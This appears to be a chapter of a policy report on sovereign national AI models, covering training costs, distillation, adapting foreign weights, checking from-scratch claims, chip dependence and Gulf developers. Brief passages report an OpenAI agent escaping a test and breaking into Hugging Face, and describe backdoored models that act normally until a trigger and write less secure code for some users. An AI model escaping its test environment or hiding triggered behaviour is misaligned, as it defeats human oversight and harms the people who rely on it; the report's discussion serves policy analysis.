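Training a frontier model is getting more expensive, but training a model to any given level of ability is getting cheaper. Better training methods alone halve the compute needed to reach a fixed level about every eight months, or cut it by a factor of about 2.8 a year, according to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Woodward and Rogoyski also say that reproducing a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than $10 million in 2026. That is roughly a tenfold fall over three years, whereas halving every eight months would give a factor of about 23, even without better chips. The tenfold figure is imprecise and rests partly on a commercial website.

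Epoch AI finds that the price of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These are prices for using a finished model, so they help a ministry budget for buying or running an existing model, but not for training one.

SK Telecom's two models show how training cost fell within one company. A.X K1 and A.X K2 both use 33 billion active parameters, but A.X K2 trained on 8.5 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. By the formula, that took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than A.X K1. At the rents in the table, A.X K2's final run costs between about half and two-thirds as much. It still beat A.X K1 across the board in SK Telecom's own tests, by more than 30 percentage points on some. The company credits stricter selection of training text, with the hardest and most useful documents coming last. Its engineers also changed the network's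 design, so better data can't explain all of the gain.

The reason A.X K2 could improve so much and still trail so far is that the frontier developers use better methods too. Suppose that a model's ability depends on its effective compute, meaning the FLOP spent on it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let frontier runs grow by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, and let the frontier now use R times as much compute as the national programme. The lag in years is then

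L = ln R / ln(g × a).

With R = 250, g = 5 and a = 2.8, the frontier's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and the lag comes to about two years. If the programme uses the same amount of compute a year later, as SK Telecom roughly did, R rises to 1,250 and the lag to 2.7 years. The new national model is 2.8 times more efficient than its predecessor and can do things the earlier one couldn't, but it is seven months further behind the frontier.

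To keep the lag constant, the programme would have to increase its compute as fast as the frontier does. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, a programme that spends $16 million on a run this year would need to spend $56 million next year and nearly $700 million three years from now. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that "a determined state can always build last year's model", which is about right if the model can be two or more years behind.

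The formula's results depend on how fast frontier runs grow. If that growth has really slowed to a factor of two a year, the programme falls behind more slowly, by about five months each year. But a 250-fold difference in compute would then represent a lag of more than three years, because the frontier would have taken longer to grow that much. The formula also assumes that better methods reach everyone at once. Companies keep some of theirs secret, which makes the real lag longer. A national team can shorten the lag by learning directly from stronger models, and this may be its most valuable shortcut.

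### Learning from a stronger model

SK Telecom started both of its models, A.X K1 and A.X K2, from random weights, but it used distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, at several points. For A.X K1, it gathered difficult documents and had open-source models rewrite them as step-by-step reasoning or as tasks for software agents. It also took topics from users' questions and science textbooks and prompted other models to write explanations of them. It wanted to extract knowledge that the models had stored but that was scarce in ordinary text. This material, together with rewritten web pages and text extracted from PDF files, added trillions of tokens. Open-source models also wrote many of the answers for post-training. For A.X K2, the company did the same with stronger open-source models.

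The saving is large because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments and the giant training run, and the student can learn from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems, ahead of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.1 at 88.4 and GLM-4.6 at 86.0. On questions about long documents, it scored 36.0, against 53.3 and 54.3 for the other two. SK Telecom attributes that gap mainly to its smaller pre-training budget. If so, generated examples helped most with skills a model can learn from worked solutions, and were a poorer substitute for scale.

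Distillation also adds a delay, because the teacher has to exist before the student's developer can generate examples, train on them and test the result. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on average this year, and SK Telecom took about four months to develop A.X K1. A team that started copying the best open-weight model on the day it came out, and worked at SK Telecom's pace, would release its own model about eight months behind the frontier, assuming the student fully matched its teacher. A student can beat its teacher in places, especially if its developer adds reinforcement learning, but beating it across the board takes the same kind of experiments and compute that distillation is meant to avoid.

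A team could shorten the delay by training its model on answers from a closed frontier model's API. The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, try to prevent this. They forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing ones, and their reasoning models generally show users a summary of the intermediate steps instead of the full text. Hiding the full reasoning probably hinders a determined copier more than the ban does, because that reasoning is the most useful training material. More than 60 percent of the examples SK Telecom prepared for A.X K1's post-training contained reasoning of this kind.

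Open-weight teachers avoid both obstacles where the licence allows it, since a national team can run them on its own machines and record all their output. The supply of new ones is less secure. Woodward and Rogoyski note reports that the United States was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could push the release of Z.ai's next model into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to a year or more. A sovereign programme that planned to use either company's new models as teachers would then have to wait too.

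## Training from scratch or adapting a foreign model

SK Telecom used other models' answers in training but started from random weights. Many governments that want a national model start from another model's weights instead. A government can buy access to a foreign company's model, host a foreign open-weight model, fine-tune one, continue its pre-training on local text, or train a model from scratch. Each successive option gives the government more control but requires more money, chips and skilled staff.

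### Buying access and hosting open weights

Buying access gives a country the best models immediately, without installing chips or hiring many engineers. But the supplier or its government can cut off that access, as happened when Anthropic suspended two models in June.

Milder limits are more likely than a complete cut-off. American developers already reserve some of their most capable systems for approved customers, and *Features and Targets* cites OpenAI's life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind as an example. Token budgets and response speeds also differ between customers, so a country could end up with a slow, rationed service without any formal ban. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which would mean Washington already treats access as a favour.

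The supplier of a hosted model also keeps the records of its use. In January, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could produce them because they were stored on its servers.

A government that hosts an open-weight model on its own machines avoids both problems, and the model stays the same until the government changes it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia's Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* notes that a provider's update can change a model's tone or output and force a customer to repeat hundreds of internal tests.

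Hosting a model locally can help in an emergency. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By Nvidia's account, which Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026) repeats, the safety filters on closed models could not tell the defenders from the attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the chips that hosting requires.

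The cost of running a model depends mostly on its size. Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at one byte each. An H200 chip has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 20 chips. AWS charges $6.24 an hour per chip in Seoul, or about $1.1 million a year for all 20. Smaller models are far cheaper to run, and the Atlantic Council describes laptops due this autumn that can run models with roughly 120 billion weights.

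Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a survey in which 51 percent of developers who used open models had got them into production, against 63 percent for closed models. Mozilla, the software foundation behind the survey report, attributes most of the difference to tooling and trust. The foreign developer of an open model can also refuse to publish the next version.

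### Adapting the weights

Fine-tuning mainly changes how a model behaves. With thousands of worked examples and a small computing cluster, a ministry can train a model to answer in Indonesian, follow official terminology or sort tax letters. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes model projects with at least $250,000 of public money but requires $2 million for infrastructure projects, because adapting a model costs much less than buying hardware.

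Continued pre-training is a deeper form of adaptation. The team takes large amounts of raw local text and trains the model to predict the next token, as the original developer did. The model can pick up vocabulary, idiom and facts that the developer's data lacked. At six operations per active weight per token, training a 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of A.X K1's run.

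The main technical danger is that the model forgets other skills while learning the new material. A team can reduce this forgetting by mixing in text like the original training data, but it usually doesn't know what that data was. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

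A government that adapts a foreign model keeps the adapted weights but still depends on a foreign developer for a better base model, and its team must repeat the adaptation whenever it moves to a new one.

A team that trains from scratch chooses the data, design, licence and date of the next version, and it can show an auditor everything that went into the weights. It also pays for the full pre-training run and the failed experiments before it. Foreign suppliers can still refuse it chips or cloud contracts, and a foreign developer can stop publishing the models it uses as teachers. CNAS labels a model "trained from scratch" whenever the project trains new base weights, whether or not it used teacher models.

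### How many projects take each route

In June 2026, CNAS could identify the base model in 25 of about 63 model projects. Meta's Llama appeared in 14 of the 25, including Indonesia's Sahabat-AI. Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. Alibaba's Qwen appears in CNAS's data for five countries: Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Some projects use more than one base model, so the counts overlap.

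Llama's lead is old, and Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's co-authors, gives it the same count of 14 in January. Qwen had one project before 2025 and gained one in each quarter of that year. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM is unusual because its makers had direct technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI and reportedly started from a proprietary Chinese base, which outsiders can't download and compare with the finished model.

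Between a third and two-fifths of the model projects in CNAS's index are trained from scratch. The index's June count lists 21 such projects out of 63, or a third, but CNAS's August commentary gives the share as "about 40 percent of all model projects" without stating the denominator. That percentage may be based on an older total. In January the index had 50 model projects, of which 17 were wholly from scratch and another four combined new training with an existing base, and those 21 made up 42 percent. Alternatively, the June count may leave out the mixed projects. If there were still four of them, the total would be 25 of 63, or 40 percent.

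### The risks of relying on others' weights

The most serious risk of adapting a foreign model is that developers could stop releasing new ones openly. Features and Targets argues that companies will eventually stop giving away models that cost so much to develop. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed on safety grounds, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. This affects every project that would have built its next version on a new Llama. Alibaba also kept some recent Qwen models closed.

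China's government may restrict supply too. On 16 October, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, and exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, before the rules were final. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers the core technology of models trained on "important data" if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter threshold.

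It is unclear how much this would hurt sovereign programmes. The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for open-source exports. But Shivam also reports, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, that the restrictions would not cover access through APIs and websites. A strict version of the rules would therefore let foreigners keep using the largest Chinese models remotely but make them harder to download, and sovereign programmes need models they can download.

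There are good reasons to worry less about the supply of open models. Companies have moved towards open releases as well as away from them. Atlantic Council notes that Alibaba promised open weights for its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, and Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open releases this summer, while Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) puts Nvidia's commitment to its own open models at $26 billion. Sovereign developers also add to the supply, since 43 of the 50 model projects in January's index had released their weights in some form or said they would. If releases stopped tomorrow, a country could keep using the models it had already downloaded.

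Licences are a smaller problem. Mistral Medium 3.5, for instance, has a modified MIT licence that, according to Tech.eu, makes an exception based on revenue. A developer can also put stricter terms on its next release. A government can protect itself by choosing a base model under a standard permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. It then faces new terms only when it adopts a new version.

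Hidden behaviour is harder to guard against. Whoever controls a model's training can teach it to act normally until it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, and then to give bad advice or insert a flaw into software. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and they can't read the weights, which are billions of numbers, as they would source code. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. The difference may not have been deliberate, because a model can pick up such habits from its training data.

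Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replies that open weights improve security because anyone can inspect them. Inspection helps, but current methods can't prove that a model has no backdoors. Outsiders can examine even less of a closed model, so this doubt is not a reason to prefer one. The practical answer is to run the model without an outside connection, check its code with separate tools, and keep it away from the most sensitive systems. Features and Targets is less reassuring, because the work that most needs frontier AI, such as national security, is also where trusting a Chinese model is riskiest.

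Adapted models also inherit political slant, and not only from Chinese models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed, which conflicted with the South Korean government's position and helped to motivate Korean models. Further training can change such answers on topics the developer thinks to test, but other slanted answers will remain. Training from scratch doesn't remove the problem if the team uses a foreign model to write part of its training text.

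### Checking a from-scratch claim

Some national models turn out to be built on foreign ones. Japan's government partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, released in March as the country's largest model, through its GENIAC programme. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3.

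The configuration file is the easiest thing to check. It lists the number of layers, their width, the vocabulary size and other settings, and software needs it to load the weights. A full match with an earlier model is a strong hint that the new model was adapted from it, but a partial match is weaker evidence. A.X K1 and DeepSeek V3 both have 61 layers and use a memory-saving method called multi-head latent attention, but A.X K1 has 192 specialised blocks ("experts") per layer and DeepSeek V3 has 256. Developers publish their designs, and anyone may copy one and start from random weights.

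The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gives a similar clue. If a Korean model has exactly the same vocabulary as a Chinese one, including rarely used Chinese fragments, its makers probably took at least the tokeniser from the Chinese model. A model with a borrowed tokeniser can still have weights trained from scratch, and a team that took foreign weights could replace the tokeniser to hide their origin.

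Comparing the weights themselves is more conclusive, provided that both models are available to download. The checker treats each layer as a long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the corresponding lists u and v:

cos = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine similarity between two models' weights is 1 when one list of weights is a scaled copy of the other. For two unrelated lists of a million random numbers centred on zero, it should differ from 0 by only about 0.001. Fine-tuning changes weights so little that the similarity to the original model usually stays near 1. But some small layers only rescale signals, and their weights are nearly all positive. If those weights average 1 with a spread of 0.1, two unrelated models score 0.99. The test is therefore convincing only for large layers. Accusers and developers argued over figures of this kind in a South Korean dispute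 about borrowed components. A copier can also shuffle the units inside a layer without changing what the model computes, so a careful checker realigns them before comparing weights.

If a developer offers only an API, the checker has to compare the models' outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) measures how similar a suspect model's outputs are to those of its alleged base and to those of unrelated control models of the same type. For a French model that writes Python, the controls should be other French or Python models. Suppose the suspect agrees with the alleged base on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 500. A standard z-test gives a z-score of about 4.5, so the difference is far larger than chance would explain. The tester reports a shared origin only if the suspect resembles the base more than it resembles any of the controls.

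*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) extracts a fingerprint using the base model's weights, then checks through the API whether a suspect model preserves it. Distillation complicates any test of behaviour, because a model trained from random weights on another model's answers may come to resemble that model.

Training records are the best way to confirm that a model was trained from scratch, though these methods can expose a false claim. A network with random weights assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so its prediction error at the first step should be about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. For A.X K1's 160,000 tokens, that is about 12. A run whose error starts at 2 began with a trained model. The developer should also have saved copies of the weights at intervals, and an inspector can briefly resume training from one copy to check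 whether the result matches the next. Few developers publish such records, but a ministry that pays for a model can make them a condition of the grant.

### Chips, servers and clouds

A model trained from scratch can still depend on foreign hardware. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, and the real share is probably higher because some entries don't name their chips. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have an American partner. CNAS counts the maker of the main hardware or base model as a partner even without a formal agreement, so the partnership figures measure dependence better than cooperation.

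The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner, however, rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and the latest update. Part of that rise may reflect what governments choose to disclose.

Poland's national model, PLLuM, depends on foreign companies for both its underlying models and its computing hardware. Consensus Drift lists PLLuM among the projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models. PLLuM's developers moved training to Helios, a supercomputer in Krakow that an official Polish source presented as a way to safeguard digital sovereignty. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Helios with 440 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and AMD supplied other processors.

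CNAS says that moving from an American cloud to a national data centre "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". The move still has some value, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, while a chip company's refusal to supply spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips takes longer to harm a data centre that already has its products. American cloud companies are responding to the demand for sovereign systems. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* reports that Microsoft now sells a version of its platform for government sites with no outside connection. Yew and colleagues warn that such offers let the seller decide what sovereignty means.

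Washington can also restrict access to the chips directly. It already controls exports of advanced chips, including to the Gulf states, and in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access to computing power. CNAS says the rule targets Chinese companies, but the rule shows that renting chips abroad does not avoid export controls.

States outside the United States and China can replace some layers much more easily than others. Most can collect their own data, fine-tune a model and host it. Richer ones can also pre-train a model, though one well behind the frontier. Servers and cloud services are partly replaceable, since France has the systems builder Eviden and the Netherlands has the cloud company Nebius, but both companies depend heavily on American chips.

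Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists Japan's Fugaku-LLM as a model pre-trained from scratch. Its developers used the Fugaku supercomputer, which has processors designed by the Japanese company Fujitsu, but the model has only 13 billion weights. SK Telecom's consortium includes the Korean chip designer Rebellions but trained A.X K1 on Nvidia hardware. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly free of American technology in the near term. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas.

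## State-owned developers in the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on American chips as much as other countries do, but they have far more public money to spend on them, and their models come from state bodies. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the research arm of a government council, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the state opened in 2019, makes Jais and K2 with several partners, mainly the technology group G42. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the national security adviser (the president's brother) controls G42. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, took over the ALLaM models from the government's data and AI authority.

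### Falcon

TII released three Falcon models during 2023, with 7, 40 and 180 billion weights. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) reports that the largest was trained on more than 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, and calls this the largest openly documented pre-training run. TII used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. The network between the chips was slow for such a job, so the team wrote its own software to spread the model across them. TII published the weights and a 600-billion-token sample of the training text, but selling hosted access to the 180-billion-weight model required its permission.

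Training Falcon-180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming six operations per weight per token. That is nearly twice as much as A.X K1, which SK Telecom trained more than two years later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the best model at the time of Falcon-180B, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly five times as much as Falcon-180B. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had used about 130 times as much compute as Falcon-180B.

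With only a fivefold gap, the team could plausibly call its model one of the three best in the world, beside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. The claim rested on the team's own tests and left out Anthropic's Claude 2. It was also soon out of date. In December 2023, three months after Falcon-180B came out, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which did better on most public tests with about 47 billion weights.

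TII then turned to small models. Falcon 2 had 11 billion weights, Falcon 3 at most 10 billion and Falcon-H1 at most 34 billion. Falcon-H1 combines Transformer and Mamba layers. Transformer layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in a long document, while Mamba layers carry forward a summary of fixed size. The combination needs less memory and runs faster than Transformer layers alone.

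In January 2026, TII (2026) announced Arabic versions with 3, 7 and 34 billion weights. The largest scored 75.36 percent on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, ahead of two models about twice its size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama-3.3 70B. Although both rivals dated from 2024, the result is useful to a ministry because the model fits on a single H200 chip when stored at one byte per weight.

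Falcon H1R, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, came out on the same day. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, credited it with "near-perfect scores on elite benchmarks". According to TII (2026), it scored 88.1 percent on a 2024 mathematics contest, whose questions had been public for nearly two years, and 34 percent on a group of harder coding and agent tests. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is more than four times as large, scored slightly lower on the harder tests.

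The newest releases are narrower still. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports three launches on 7 October: a speech-recognition model, a model that reads Arabic text in images, and Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model TII adapted from Falcon-H1 Arabic. Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026) presents the model as a way to capture the local dialect and culture. Recent Falcon versions rank among the top open models only when compared with small or Arabic models, although Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* says that Falcon has ranked among the world's top open models since 2023.

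### Jais and K2

Jais, a model with 13 billion weights, came out in August 2023. MBZUAI, G42 and Cerebras, an American maker of wafer-sized processors, trained it from scratch on a supercomputer in California. Good Arabic text is scarce, so they supplemented 116 billion Arabic tokens with 279 billion English ones. The run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Falcon-180B took. The developers later added versions adapted from Llama 2.

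*How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (DW, 2026) quotes researchers who called Jais's results "surprisingly poor", but this criticism is hard to weigh because the researchers are anonymous and the article reports no test.

The K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi models. MBZUAI trained the first from scratch in 2024, with 65 billion weights. K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, followed in September 2025 and was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It is probably why CNAS lists the UAE among the countries with Qwen-based projects. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of K2 Think's test problems also appeared in its training data and that its headline scores relied on help from a second model. DW also reports that independent researchers thought its performance was overstated.

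MBZUAI soon replaced the foreign base model with K2-V2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained from scratch. It built the next version of K2 Think on K2-V2, which is fully open, unlike Falcon. K2 Horizon, the 2026 model, has 375 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, and scores about half as high as frontier models on the Artificial Analysis index.

### ALLaM and HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority built most of the first ALLaM models from Llama 2. Llama's tokeniser broke Arabic words into many fragments, so Arabic text took more time and computation to process. The team added Arabic tokens to the vocabulary and continued pre-training on a mixture of Arabic and English, to guard against the models losing their English. It also trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

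HUMAIN took over the ALLaM family when Saudi Arabia founded the company in May 2025. *يحدث الآن*, an admiring column in the newspaper Okaz, says that a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model runs the company's chatbot, HUMAIN Chat, and that more than 600 specialists supervised its training. It also claims that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude think in English and translate, whereas ALLaM "thinks in Arabic". That claim fits badly with the early versions of ALLaM, which started from Llama 2.

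HUMAIN commissioned its largest model so far, humain-m3, from MiniMax, a Shanghai company. The model was unveiled in September 2026 and has 428 billion weights (HUMAIN, 2026). MiniMax made it by continuing to pre-train its own M3 line on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. If every weight were active, a trillion tokens would need about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than A.X K1's run. The model activates only some of its weights for each token, so the real figure is probably several times lower.

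HUMAIN says humain-m3 had the highest average score on seven public Arabic benchmarks among the frontier models it tested. Because the questions are public, they may have been in the training text of any of these models, including MiniMax's. HUMAIN planned to publish the weights in October under MiniMax's community licence, so a Chinese company's terms would govern a model that the Saudi state had paid for.

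The kingdom is also working with American companies. In August, HUMAIN (2026) announced plans to offer ALLaM through Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot services. *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026) reports that the company has promised an open-weight model for December with 3 trillion parameters, which would be slightly larger than Kimi K3. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October could become a problem if a Chinese developer supplied the base model again.

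The table lists Gulf models by what their developers started from.

| Model | Release | Weights | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | random weights |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | random weights |
| K2 | May 2024 | 65 billion | random weights |
| First ALLaM models | 2024 | 7 to 70 billion | mostly Llama 2 (United States) |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen2.5 (China) |
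| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | random weights |
| Falcon H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | Falcon-H1 (UAE) |
| humain-m3 | September 2026 | 428 billion | MiniMax-M3 (China) |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | Falcon-H1 Arabic (UAE) |

### The exchange with Washington

During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a data centre campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Trump administration had just cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports to countries such as the UAE, according to Reuters' *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* cites reports of a pending deal for as many as 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

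The main condition concerned China. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. DW cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, as saying that the UAE had already severed all AI ties with China in 2023. Yet Maccioni reported for Reuters in October 2025 that the campus deal was still not final because American officials worried about the UAE's closeness to China. That same month, Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. MBZUAI had released its Qwen-based model only weeks before. Either the ban covers only certain companies and kinds of equipment, or it is loosely enforced.

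Washington approved the first sales in November 2025, allowing G42 and HUMAIN each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Khaleej Times' *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (2026) says that the Emirati approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards overseen jointly with the United States. The first batch had arrived by 8 May 2026, a year after the announcement. The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, told a Washington audience that his country was "not hedging" and "not diversifying away".

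Saudi Arabia appears to have kept more freedom to work with both the United States and China. HUMAIN commissioned humain-m3 from MiniMax less than a year after Washington approved American chips for the company. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships. The Okaz column also lists three Huawei data centres in the kingdom.

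Most of the Abu Dhabi campus does not exist yet. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank for $30 billion. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that in August the builder, Khazna, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. Officials quoted in Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) said 500 megawatts were due this year, but every other account gives 200. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described everything beyond the first phase as still only planned. In November, an industry report that Al Bayan obtained still listed the first 200 megawatts as likely to start in the fourth quarter.

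The same report gives a target of adding 250 megawatts each quarter after that. At that pace, the campus would reach 5 gigawatts nearly five years after the first buildings open. The whole country had 476 megawatts of working data centres in 2026, about 45 percent of the Gulf's total.

Chip supply may also limit the project. Based on Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of cluster power, G42's 35,000 chips would use only about 45 to 63 megawatts, though newer chips draw more. G42 or its American tenants need further licences to fill even the first two buildings.

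The investment figures are much larger than any of this and are hard to add up. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the technology commitments of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at roughly $2.5 trillion. Al Otaiba cites $1 trillion that the UAE has already invested in the United States and $1.4 trillion more over ten years, but those sums include energy and manufacturing. MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* puts the UAE's AI investment since 2024 at $148 billion. HUMAIN plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia units, about 17 times the number that Washington approved for the company in November 2025. Okaz prices them at $18 billion to $24 billion.

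### Data centres as military targets

The war that began in February 2026 showed that data centres in the Gulf could be attacked, a risk that the deals had mostly ignored. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian missiles and drones hit Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. Six months later, Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted. Simanjuntak's *Iran Is Hitting Data Centers* reports that on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that 18 American companies in the Gulf were "legitimate targets". In April, an Iranian military video showed a map of the Stargate site, which lies near an air base that hosts American troops.

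Reuters' sources say the UAE now plans to spread the campus over several sites, put some facilities underground and add air defences. Military data might be stored inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and the first phase should continue with some extra protection.

A dispersed campus needs a separate grid connection, cooling and backup power at each site, and it is less suited to large training runs, which work best when the chips sit close together. Distance matters less for inference, so dispersal would suit serving OpenAI's paying customers better than training a Gulf developer's frontier model. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* cites an estimate that walls and protected servers add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data centre. On the $30 billion first phase, that would add $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. The estimate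 comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, and it doesn't appear to cover missile interceptors.

Analysts disagree about how badly the war has damaged the region's plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute calls it misguided to declare them over (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, 2026). He told DW that the UAE still has the energy, land and political will to build at scale. Khazna's existing data centres kept running throughout the war. But the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz delayed hardware deliveries, and in October a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards threatened AI facilities again. CSIS reports that Gulf governments are asking whether their alignment with Washington caused the threat instead of protecting them from it. Hosting American companies to secure a supply of AI may also make a state a target for those companies' enemies.

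### What the models contributed

The strongest evidence that the models themselves mattered is technical and comes from 2023, when a state institute with little history in the field trained a model close to the leading ones, published it and documented the work. The K2 line has since given researchers a fully open model of respectable quality, and TII's small Arabic models do well for their size. None of these models put the UAE at the frontier for long.

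It is harder to show that the models helped to win the chips. Washington's approvals of November 2025 suggest they mattered little, because HUMAIN received the same allowance as G42. HUMAIN was six months old, and the first versions of its Arabic model family mostly started from Meta's weights. If years of training Falcon, Jais and K2 had made Abu Dhabi a more credible partner by showing it could run large clusters, the Emirati allowance should have been larger. The known conditions of the approvals concern China, security and investment, not the models. The UAE did get the larger campus, but Chatham House attributes that to its electricity and wealth.

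Speed is probably a bigger attraction of Gulf energy than price. At the 7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Al Bayan reports for Abu Dhabi, a 1-gigawatt cluster running all year would use about $610 million of electricity, which is small compared with the $30 billion it costs to build. The National notes that Emirati state companies plan power plants, power lines and much of the demand together, while an American developer can wait years for a grid connection. One project pairs 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027, at a cost of $6.1 billion. On this reading, the Gulf contributes money, land and a government that can build quickly, and the models are a relatively inexpensive sideline.

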